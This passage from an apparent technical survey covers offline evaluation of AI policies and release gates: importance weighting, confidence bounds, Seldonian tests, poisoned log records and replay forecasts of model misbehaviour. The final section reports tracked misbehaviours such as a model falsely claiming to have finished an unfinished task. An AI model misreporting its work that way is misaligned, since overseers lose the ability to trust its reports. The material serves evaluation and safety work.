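Fitted Q evaluation doesn't multiply importance weights, but it can also fail on long sequences. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) make two favorable assumptions: every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in d known features, and the log covers those features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary regression would then need only a moderate number of records. For H decisions in a row, they prove that for every estimation method there is some problem on which it needs on the order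 of (d/2)^H records to come within a fixed error with 90% probability. With ten features and 20 decisions, that is about 10^14 records.

The hard problems need only two actions and roughly d × H states. They are hard because the error from each round of fitting enters the values used to fit the next round, and it can grow by a constant factor every time. This is a worst case, and real conversations may be easier. Wang, Foster and Kakade give two ways to avoid the problem. Either the log must resemble the data that the candidate would produce, or the features must meet a much stronger condition, such as the Bellman completeness described in the previous section. The first requires the update to be small, and developers can't easily verify the second.

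### Causes that nobody recorded

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% among the severely ill and from 90% to 95% among the others. The doctors can see who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. In the records, 67% of treated patients survive, compared with 82% of untreated patients.

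The drug helps both groups but appears to do harm because the sickest patients receive it, a problem called confounding. A policy that treats everyone has a true value of 77.5%, and one that treats no one has a true value of 70%. All the methods from the previous section would estimate these values at 67% and 82%, and a larger log would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Confounding can arise when users choose which model answers them. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and also rate short summaries highly, so the model's ratings partly reflect the preferences of the people who choose it. Confounding doesn't arise when the assistant draws its replies at random, using only recorded information.

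Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment can fix the comparison. In the experiment, chance decides which model answers, and users rate the outputs. The developers use these ratings to estimate r*(x, m), the average rating of output m in situation x. They then run each model a on stored situations and average the estimated ratings of its outputs:

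q(x, a) = E[ r*(x, M) ], where M is an output of model a in situation x

This method gives the right answer without the large log, which can only reduce the noise. It still requires overlap, meaning that the experiment must have covered the kinds of output each model produces. The proof also applies only to single rounds, because in a longer exchange the user's hidden preferences begin to influence what the model writes.

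Jin and Syrgkanis tested several estimators on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models. They measured regret, the gap in score between the best summary available and the one from the recommended model. With 20 randomised ratings and no log, regret was 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that also had 2,000 logged ratings. With 200 randomised ratings and no log, regret fell to 0.0121, slightly below the log-based methods, which remained at 0.0128. The log alone also gave a regret of 0.0128, so hidden preferences did little harm here. The test provides little evidence of how much harm they do in practice, because the researchers built both the log and the experiment by resampling summaries that a language model had scored.

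### Treatment policies for sepsis

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, faces all these difficulties. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains, trials on patients are often infeasible or even unethical, so researchers use intensive-care records both to learn treatment policies and to evaluate them. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem.

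The number of usable records falls quickly as trajectories get longer. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a sepsis simulator in which, at each step, a patient may or may not receive antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and a ventilator, which makes eight combinations. Suppose a learned policy recommends exactly one combination at each step, and the doctors' choice matches it 70% of the time. After ten steps, the doctors have followed the policy throughout for only about 2.8% of patients (0.7^10). In a database of 10,000 patients, about 280 have a weight above zero, and the outcomes of the others do not affect the whole-trajectory estimate. The 280 may also be unusual, since doctors and the policy probably agree most often about patients who need little treatment.

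Confounding is also a problem, because doctors act on things they see at the bedside that don't reach the database. In a simulator, researchers can hide part of the patient's state and check the estimate against the policy's true value, but for real patients they don't have that value. *TECM* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to heparin, a drug whose use in sepsis is still controversial, and describes evaluating such strategies as a significant challenge even now.

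### How accurate the estimators are in tests

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs with a few steps to a video game with 1,000 steps. They varied the length of the sequences, the amount of data and the difference between the two policies. They ran each candidate policy 10,000 times to find its true value, and counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the most accurate one.

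| Estimator | Conditions that suit it | How often it was near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (a blend of doubly robust and direct estimates) with fitted Q evaluation | Badly wrong models | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Random environments, very different policies | 23.7% |
| Ratios of state visits | Long sequences, similar policies | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with multi-step fitted Q | Badly wrong models, ample computing power | 17.3% |
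| Multi-step fitted Q | Moderately different policies, ample computing power | 15.0% |
| Self-normalised per-decision weighting | Short sequences, similar policies | 4.7% |

No method was consistently best, and the most successful one was near the top in fewer than a third of the tests. Long sequences and large differences between the policies made every method less accurate. When the logging policy's probabilities had to be estimated and the estimates were poor, simple direct methods were more accurate than both weighting and doubly robust methods. The percentages compare the methods only with each other, so a method can be near the top and still be far from the true value. Developers who can't run the candidate policy don't know which row of the table applies to their case.

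*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later benchmark, DOPE, which Fu and colleagues published in 2021. It provides six baseline methods and many candidate policies, including snapshots of the same policy at different stages of training, which resemble the successive updates a release gate receives. DOPE measures both how close estimates are to the true values and how well they identify the best candidate. One measure, regret@k, is the difference in true value between the best candidate overall and the best of the k candidates with the highest estimates. If three candidates have true values of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.66, and the first two receive the highest estimates, regret@2 is 0.02.

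Low regret is enough for choosing which candidate to test next. According to the survey, developers may still need a policy's absolute value to judge the cost and danger of releasing it. An estimator can rank candidates perfectly and still overrate them all, in which case a gate that compares their scores with a fixed threshold would let bad ones through.

### Attempts with language models

Evaluating only a few of the decisions behind a text can keep the weights manageable. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health coach with seven student users and 280 rated replies. They evaluated which tool the coach used (none, web search, code or email) and whether it wrote concisely or in detail, which makes eight combinations.

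The coach's probabilities had to be reconstructed with classifiers. For the choice of tool, the reconstructed probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.157 on average, a large error for a number in the denominator of an importance weight.

A policy of always using a tool had an estimated total reward of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the rewards are combined. Always using a tool scored higher only when the weights in the total depended on the user's health literacy. It scored slightly lower on user satisfaction and lower on the unweighted score for tool results and engagement.

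In Ozolcer and Bae's study, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. A gate that checks only the average across all users would have missed this possible harm. However, the study had only seven users in four groups, fewer than two per group on average, so the result may reflect one person's taste. Ozolcer and Bae also treat each turn separately and don't claim to estimate the value of whole conversations.

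Xiang and colleagues compare the meanings of replies instead of their exact words. In their setting, people have rated an older model's replies, and the developers want to know how people would rate a newer model's. The estimate starts with an AI judge's scores for the newer model's replies and then corrects them:

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new reply j) + Σᵢ wᵢ · (human ratingᵢ − ĝ(old reply i))

Here ĝ is the judge's score and N is the number of new replies. A separate model turns each prompt-reply pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method chooses weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, so that the weighted old replies lie as close as possible to the new ones in this space. ("Optimal transport" is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.) The method doesn't need token probabilities, but it does need new replies from the candidate.

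In estimates of how often people preferred GPT-4's replies to those of other models, the new method had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.088 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.153 for a much larger AI judge on its own. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another dataset, the new method's advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.103 against the doubly robust estimator's 0.125, and its results varied a lot between runs. An error of 0.05 may be acceptable when comparing two generations of models, but it could exceed the difference between one night's update and the next.

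The method also needs its own kind of overlap. The older model must have written replies with similar meanings, and the judge's errors must be similar for similar replies. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that two texts that differ only in a "not" may lie close together in such representations but have very different consequences.

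One approach is for agents, which are language models that act over many steps, for example by shopping on a website. It trains a world model on the log to predict what the agent will see and what reward it will earn after each action. The candidate policy then acts inside this simulation.

The researchers tested the world model on four sets of tasks. In most tests, they took one agent, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and checked whether the estimates ranked the five resulting policies correctly. The world model's rank correlation averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. Fitted Q evaluation averaged 0.10, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and plain importance weighting −0.61. Self-normalised weighting reached 0.48, but the researchers attribute its good results partly to numerical ties between weights too small for the computer to represent.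 The weight for a single sequence could reach e^35, or about 10^15.

This is the clearest evidence so far that the older estimators fail for language-model agents, but it is weaker evidence that the world model is ready to be used for release decisions, because telling an agent from a half-random copy of itself is easier than telling two competent updates apart. Most comparisons also included only five policies, so the uncertainty is large, and in one case the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that they measured rankings, not the accuracy of the values.

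### Designing the log in advance

Developers control what goes into the next log. If the incumbent had asked the clarifying question C in 5% of conversations, a log of 10,000 would contain about 500 C's. If only 20% of users like C, the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of 0.018, which would add an error of 0.005 to the estimate of the candidate's value. The company would lose about 170 thumbs-ups, because 500 users would receive a reply with a 20% success rate instead of the usual 54%. If the incumbent had asked C in only 0.1% of conversations, the company would lose about three thumbs-ups, but the error added to the estimate of the candidate's value would be 0.038.

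Douglas and colleagues work out the best probabilities for the inverse-propensity estimator. If the developers know nothing about the candidate or the rewards, giving every action the same probability minimises the worst-case error. If they know both, and rewards are either 0 or 1, the best logging policy is

π₀(a|x) ∝ π(a|x) · √q(x, a)

In one example, users accept one recommendation 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. To evaluate a candidate that makes the popular recommendation 10% of the time, the logging policy should make it 25% of the time. This log gives an estimate at least as precise as running the candidate itself, and users fare at least as well while the company collects it. But the 25% figure depends on the acceptance rates. Developers who knew those rates exactly wouldn't need the log, and in practice they have only rough predictions.

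Rough predictions can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and a candidate policy that recommends the best ten for each user. A logging policy that chose among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards needed 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 records from uniform logging. It would also have spared users a long run of random recommendations. But a log limited to those ten items can't be used to evaluate a later candidate that recommends an item outside them.

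*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for the actions it covers and tries only the others on users, as few times as possible. This still exposes some users to untested replies. If an assistant first learned to ask clarifying questions last night, no earlier logging policy could have included them on purpose.

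## Turning an estimate into a pass or a block

In the two-reply example, the log of 100 replies gives an inverse-propensity estimate of 0.775 for the candidate, while the incumbent has a value of 0.54. The candidate looks much better, but another log of the same size could easily have given an estimate 0.15 higher or lower. A release gate therefore needs a rule for how much to allow for chance. The usual rule is to release the candidate only if a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its value is still high enough.

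### The safety test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe a test of this kind. The developers first choose a floor, which is the lowest value they will accept, and δ, the largest risk they will take of releasing a policy below the floor. The floor is often the incumbent's value, and δ is often 0.05. The test has four steps:

1. Split the log into two parts. The researchers put a fifth of the records in the first part and the rest in the second.
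2. Use the first part to choose one candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. This is a number L that exceeds the true value in at most a share δ of the logs the developers might have collected.
4. Release the candidate if L is at or above the floor. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.

Suppose the 100 replies are the second part of the log. A simple bound comes from Student's t-test:

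L = V̂ − t · s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards wᵢrᵢ, which is 1.47, and t is 1.66 for δ = 0.05 and 100 records. The bound is 0.775 − 0.244 = 0.531, just below the floor of 0.54, so the incumbent stays. This is a false block, because the candidate's true value is 0.66. With 1,000 replies in the expected proportions, the estimate would fall to 0.66, but the bound would rise to 0.59 and the candidate would pass.

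The candidate policy narrowly passes on the same 100 records if the developers test the difference between the two policies instead. Each record then contributes (w − 1)r, and the average difference is 0.225, with a lower bound of 0.008, which is above zero. Both tests are legitimate, but the developers have to pick one before they see the results, because trying both gives a bad candidate two chances to pass.

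In step 2, Thomas and colleagues use the first part of the log to search for a candidate. They predict L for each policy and choose the one with the highest estimated value among those they expect to clear the floor. With few records, this search tends to find policies that look good only by chance and then fail the test, so the researchers restrict it to mixtures of the incumbent and a new policy. In a half-and-half mixture, an action that the incumbent takes 40% of the time can have a probability between 20% and 70%, depending on the new policy.

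### What the guarantee covers

The probability of releasing a policy whose value is below the floor is guaranteed to be at most δ. The share of released policies that are below the floor can be much higher than δ, because it also depends on the base rate of bad candidates and on how many good ones pass.

The guarantee does not limit false blocks, so a gate that blocked every update would satisfy it. It covers average reward as the company records it, so some groups of users may be worse off after a pass. It also applies to a single test, and the risks add up over successive releases.

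Thomas and colleagues also emphasise that the guarantee is only approximate unless users and rewards behave in the future as they did in the log. They mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because this condition fails.

The lower bound remains valid when replies are missing from the log, because the method rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1, and scoring a missing reply as 0 can only lower the estimate on average. A self-normalised estimate doesn't have this guarantee.

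### Three ways to compute the bound

The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is approximately normally distributed. Concentration inequalities avoid this assumption. The best known, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

L = V̂ − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where b is the largest weighted reward that could possibly occur. In the two-reply example b is 4, and an estimate of 0.66 would need about 1,700 records to clear the floor of 0.54, compared with about 340 for the t-test. Long conversations make the inequality useless. In the earlier example of 20-turn sessions, a weight can reach 1.6^20, or about 12,000. Even with 100,000 sessions, the bound would be about 47 below the estimate, although the value itself lies between 0 and 1.

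A companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), solves this problem by capping each weighted reward at a number c. If Ȳ is the average of the capped values and s their standard deviation, the bound is

L = Ȳ − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Capping can only lower the average of non-negative numbers, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. A small c lowers Ȳ, while a large c increases the last term. The researchers set aside 5% of the records to choose c, because choosing it on the records used to compute the bound would invalidate the guarantee.

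They tried this on mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. They had 100,000 logged attempts with an average weighted reward of 0.191. The largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in the log was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. The new inequality, which worked best with a cap of around 100, gave 0.154.

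The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the records themselves. The developers draw a sample of n records from the log, with replacement, and compute its average. They repeat this 2,000 times and take a low percentile of the averages as the bound, with corrections for bias and skew.

Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods on random numbers from a skewed distribution, which they chose to resemble weighted rewards. They also used the methods to improve a policy for mountain car.

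| Method | Assumption | Errors at δ = 5% on skewed numbers | Logged attempts needed in mountain car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality with capping | Independent records, no negative values | None in 100,000 trials per sample size | 900, or 400 when restricted to mixtures |
| t-test | The average is roughly normal | Below 5% in small samples, close to 5% in large ones | Fewer than the concentration inequality |
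| Bootstrap | The log resembles the population it came from | About 5% at every sample size | As few as 50 |

The t-test is conservative here because a few huge values raise both the average and the standard deviation, so an estimate that is too high usually comes with a wide margin. This depends on the direction of the skew. When the rare extreme values are harms and the developers need an upper bound, a sample that contains none of them makes both the average and the margin too small.

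The researchers' full procedure, which repeatedly improves a policy, wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of the mountain car trials, although the setting allowed 5%. It made no errors in a simple grid-world or a digital marketing task, but the marketing result is weak evidence because the curves were averaged over only ten trials.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can narrow the interval without collecting more real records. The method generates synthetic sequences with a model and corrects their average using reweighted real sequences, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects a reward model. In simulations and on hospital records, the resulting intervals contained the true values and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone.

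### How much data digital marketing needed

The companion paper also shows what the test requires on a realistic problem. Thomas and colleagues simulated visitors to a Fortune 50 company's website, using data from the site. At each of 20 steps, a policy sees 31 numbers describing the visitor and chooses between two classes of advertisement. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Clicks are so rare that most sequences contain none.

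The incumbent earned 0.0765 clicks per sequence and the candidate 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With 2 million logged sequences, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough for the candidate to pass. The researchers say that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. After another 3 million sequences, the bound rose to 0.0803. They then deployed the candidate in the simulator, and a further million sequences supported keeping it.

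The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect millions of records. A smaller company might need months to collect that many, and a company that retrains every night would have replaced the candidate long before the test could pass it. Recomputing the bound as data arrive also gives a bad candidate extra chances to pass, which matters even more in continuously monitored live tests.

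A useful by-product is a curve showing how confident the developers are that the policy's value exceeds each possible floor. A manager who can tolerate a loss of 1% but not 10% can read the risk of each from the curve, instead of receiving only a yes or no.

### Tests for harms other than a low reward

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extend the idea to any harm that users can measure. They call an algorithm a "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

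Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy or model that the algorithm returns, and g measures the undesirable behavior, with positive values being unacceptable. The safety test above is the special case in which g is the floor minus the policy's value. When the algorithm can't show that any candidate meets the condition, it returns "no solution found". An overview from UMass, the University of Massachusetts, explains why the condition is a probability: an algorithm that had to be certain of doing no harm could never act.

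In one experiment, the researchers used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to improve the rule for how much insulin a person injects before a meal. They defined g as the increase in dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a rule in 200 trials, and it could improve on the starting rule with three to six months of data.

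A release gate can require a candidate to meet several such conditions, for example on average reward, medical errors and complaints from new users. The developers don't need to lower δ for this, because a candidate that violates any condition must still pass that condition's test, which happens with probability at most δ. But more tests also make it more likely that a good candidate is blocked. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. The framework also doesn't protect against harms that nobody thought to define.

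Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the method to language models. They use people's comparisons of pairs of replies to train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. They then train the assistant to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harmfulness score below a limit. The trained assistant answers prompts held back from training, and it passes if a t-test's upper bound on its average harmfulness score is at or below the limit. This test needs no importance weights, because the scored replies come from the assistant being tested.

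With δ = 0.1, the researchers ran 30 trials on a small model and found no unsafe results. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would barely rule out a failure rate above 10% at 95% confidence, but these trials weren't independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed, so the experiment didn't show the test blocking an unsafe one. The researchers also ran the new method once at each of five limits, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. It met every limit, while an earlier method without the safety test failed the two strictest.

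The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may not match real harm. Because the model was trained only on comparisons, adding the same number to every score would fit the data equally well, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. An average can also hide rare harms. A dangerous reply that occurs once in 10,000 prompts has a 67% chance of not appearing in a sample of 4,000.

### Choosing among several candidates

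Suppose a company trains 20 candidates, all as good as the incumbent, and measures each with a standard error of one point. The best-looking one will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, because the largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87. With 100 candidates, the exaggeration is about 2.5 points. If each of the 20 has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

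These figures assume that the errors are independent. Candidates evaluated on the same log have correlated errors, and if the correlation is 0.75, the exaggeration for 20 candidates falls by half, to about 0.9 points.

One remedy is to choose the winner on some records and test it on fresh ones. The luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over, so the new estimate is right on average. The safety test therefore splits the log and tests only one candidate on the second part. This leaves fewer records for the test, but setting aside a fifth of the log to choose the winner raises the standard error by only 12%.

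The other remedy is to test all the candidates on the same records with stricter bounds that hold for all of them simultaneously. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, a candidate's estimate must be 2.8 standard errors above the floor instead of 1.6.

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine this correction with candidates that follow the incumbent where the evidence is weak. They find a set of policies that all look nearly optimal on the training data. Where these policies disagree, the candidate abstains and does what the incumbent would do. Cases where the candidate and the incumbent act alike add no noise to the estimated difference between them, so a candidate that changes only a few well-supported decisions is easier to approve. They build several candidates that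 differ in how often they abstain, test each with a corrected bound, and release the first that passes.

In more than 2,000 simulated runs with δ = 0.05, the method released a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, testing only the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. With 1,000 or more, abstention produced larger and more frequent improvements than that approach or the 2015 method. The theory covers only choices between two actions, a much simpler setting than free text.

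In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how companies choose N when they use best-of-N sampling with language models. The language model generates N replies, and a scoring model selects the one with the highest score. The ordinary model is the case N = 1, and each larger N is another candidate policy. Raising N always raises the score, but the replies may get worse if the scoring model has flaws.

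The importance weights are unusually simple here. If no two replies have the same score, a logged reply has a weight of N · F^(N−1), where F is the probability that another reply from the model to the same prompt would score lower. For N = 8, a reply at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8 and a median reply has a weight of 0.06. The developers can estimate F by sampling more replies, without knowing the token probabilities. With N = 256, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring replies, and the effective sample size of a log of 3,973 prompts was only about 25.

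The researchers compute lower bounds on the improvement for all values of N at once. They simulate how much chance could inflate the most exaggerated estimate and use that amount as the margin for every N. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this accounts for chance errors that the candidates' estimates share. The rule then chooses the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

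They tested the rule on school mathematics problems, including one pairing of a model and a scorer for which every N above 1 made the results worse. The table compares that pairing with one in which larger values of N helped the same model.

| Rule and estimator | Flawed scorer: runs that did harm | Flawed scorer: average change | Good scorer: average gain (3.11 points possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
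| Highest estimate, weights only | 77% | −0.84 points | 2.57 points |
| Highest estimate, doubly robust | 73% | −0.82 points | 2.91 points |
| Lower bound, weights only | 1% | 0.00 points | 0.38 points |
| Lower bound, doubly robust | 14% | −0.19 points | 2.23 points |

The lower bound prevented most of the harm, but the version that prevented nearly all of it also gave up most of the possible gain. The 14% is a reason for caution about the guarantee, which holds only as the log grows without limit. Schweisthal and colleagues link the 14% to intervals that were too narrow at large N. At N = 256, their nominal 95% intervals for the doubly robust estimator contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of runs.

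### When a few records are wrong

All these bounds assume the log is accurate. In the two-reply example, a mistaken thumbs-up on one more B reply would raise the t-test bound from 0.531 to 0.559, and the blocked candidate would pass. In the 20-turn sessions, one record with the largest possible weight could add 0.12 to an estimate based on 100,000 sessions.

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how far false records can raise the lower bound in the worst case. They used a grid-world and a diabetes simulation, each with 1,500 genuine records and a candidate worse than the incumbent. In the diabetes simulation, the candidate was worth 0.145 and the incumbent 0.218. They computed the bounds with Hoeffding's inequality.

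With self-normalised weights, one false record was enough to make the test accept the worse policy in both simulations. With ordinary weights, it took 49, or about 3% of the enlarged log. A record can have this much influence if the candidate is far more likely than the incumbent to produce it and its reward is high. Ordinary weighting isn't necessarily more robust, because its bound started much further below the floor.

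Such records can come from ordinary errors as well as from an attacker. The researchers point out that 49 records could be one morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump, and that hospital logs may rely on handwritten notes. Their analysis covers the worst case, so random mistakes will usually do less damage.

Their more robust algorithm, Panacea, caps the importance weights. The developers specify the largest number of false records they expect and how far they will let those records raise the bound, and the algorithm calculates the cap from these. At the strictest setting for self-normalised weights, it took 65 false records instead of one to fool the test in the diabetes simulation, and no number the researchers tried was enough in the grid-world. At the loosest setting, one false record was still enough in the diabetes simulation.

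The protection depends on a realistic limit on the number of false records, which developers may be able to estimate from known error rates in their data processing. A stricter cap also reduces the influence of genuine records with large weights, so the gate keeps the incumbent policy more often.

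## Running the candidate on real traffic without showing its answers

A log of the incumbent's conversations contains no rewards for replies the incumbent never gave, such as the clarifying question C. The developers can still find out how often the candidate would ask that question, and whether it would make sense, by running the candidate on real messages without showing users its answers.

Developers can test a candidate on real traffic without showing its answers by using either a shadow run, which uses live messages, or a replay simulation, which uses recorded conversations. A shadow run also tests the surrounding system, including whether the candidate receives the right data and answers in time at busy hours. A replay doesn't test this, but developers can repeat it as often as they like and give several candidates the same conversations.

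*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns policies for choosing how an AI system should handle each task, recommends a replay, then a shadow run, then limited use on low-risk tasks, and then a randomised comparison.

### What a shadow run can measure

A shadow run shows how often the candidate and the incumbent would act differently. Suppose each policy sends questions to a cheap model or an expensive one, and the two policies choose the same model for 98% of questions. Where they agree, the users' real reactions apply to both, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policies' average rewards per question can differ by at most 0.02.

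This bound is useless for free text, because two models rarely write exactly the same reply. It also weakens in long sessions. If the policies disagree on 2% of turns, independently from turn to turn, about a third of 20-turn sessions contain at least one disagreement. After the first disagreement, the rest of the session no longer shows what the candidate would have faced.

When the actions differ, the developers need an estimate of what the candidate's action would have led to. For policies that control computer networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the score

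Δ = Ĉ(s, a_candidate) − Ĉ(s, a_incumbent)

where Ĉ is a model that predicts the cost of an action in state s. A positive score means that the candidate's action looks riskier. The advice is to continue the shadow run until the score is stable across different traffic conditions and link failures. This is the direct method applied to live data, so the developers again can't check its predictions for actions that nobody took.

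Some faults are visible without any such prediction. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes simulated robots whose upgraded components went through isolated tests and then a shadow stage. The isolated tests found 48 faults per simulation run. The shadow stage found at least 25 more, including eight cases of unstable retrying, a fault the isolated tests missed completely. The "live" conditions were simulated too, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many faults a company would find on real traffic.

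### A silent run in a children's hospital

Public accounts of reward-trained policies rarely describe their shadow runs in detail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses Meta's learned policy for bidding in advertising auctions and mentions shadow tests as one part of running such a system besides the learning algorithm. Shadow runs are better documented in medicine, though mostly for models that make predictions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a stage of "silent evaluation", in which the model processes real clinical data but its output doesn't enter the medical record or influence decisions.

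Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent evaluation of a model that predicts how long a child with a heart condition will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, and the researchers later compared them month by month with the actual lengths of stay.

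The silent run measured how accurate the model was on new patients, using the hospital's own systems. Hiding the predictions made this measurement more accurate, because clinicians who saw a predicted stay of five days might have planned for a discharge on day five. But the run couldn't measure whether the predictions would help anyone. *DEPLOYR*, which presents a framework for running machine-learning models inside electronic medical records, says silent trials can reveal broken data connections and mistakes in how researchers selected patients for training. It considers the ultimate question to be how using the model affects patients or hospital operations.

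A chat assistant is harder to evaluate silently than a model that predicts how long a child will stay in hospital. The stay has a definite length whatever the model predicts, so every hidden prediction can eventually be scored. Users can't rate a hidden reply because they never see it.

### The missing reactions and the missing turns

After release, the candidate's average reward per turn would be

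E[ q(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_π and a from π

where d_π describes how often the candidate's own conversations reach each state. A shadow run or replay whose replies are scored by a judge ĝ instead estimates

E[ ĝ(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_π₀ and a from π

The replies come from the right policy, but the judge replaces the users, and the incumbent's conversations replace the candidate's.

To see why the second replacement matters, suppose users are frustrated in 10% of the incumbent's turns. The incumbent gets a thumbs-up on 60% of ordinary turns and 30% of frustrated ones, or 57% overall. The candidate gets 62% and 32%. On the incumbent's conversations it would score 59%, so even a perfect judge would rate it as an improvement. But if the candidate's habit of asking questions annoys people, and users are frustrated in 30% of its own turns, it will get only 53% after release.

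In a shadow run, the candidate responds to a conversation in which the earlier replies are all the incumbent's. If the candidate would have asked "Which model of router do you have?", the user's next message doesn't answer the question, because the user never saw it. The run therefore shows the candidate's individual replies, but not how a conversation would develop if users saw them.

The incumbent also influences which tasks arrive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that recorded work can be artificially easy if the incumbent policy sent the hard tasks elsewhere. A new policy may also change what arrives later, and a replay can't capture all of that feedback. If people have learned not to ask an assistant legal questions, for example, its traffic will contain few of them. Neither a replay nor a shadow run will then show how a more capable candidate would handle the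 legal questions it would attract.

### OpenAI's forecasts

The most detailed test of replay simulation is the study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, published in June 2026. They used replays to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
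2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and measure how often it occurs in the replies. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the model's real conversations. Check whether the list of misbehaviours missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

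The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned misleading or unhelpful conduct, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Another language model graded the replies. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

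The study compared the replay with "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave and that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports. The set covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where none of the models failed on any of the prompts, so the set couldn't indicate a change.

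For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, about as good as chance. Small changes may matter less for a release decision, but they are most of what a company that retrains every night would see.

The forecast rates were also often roughly right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might have a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

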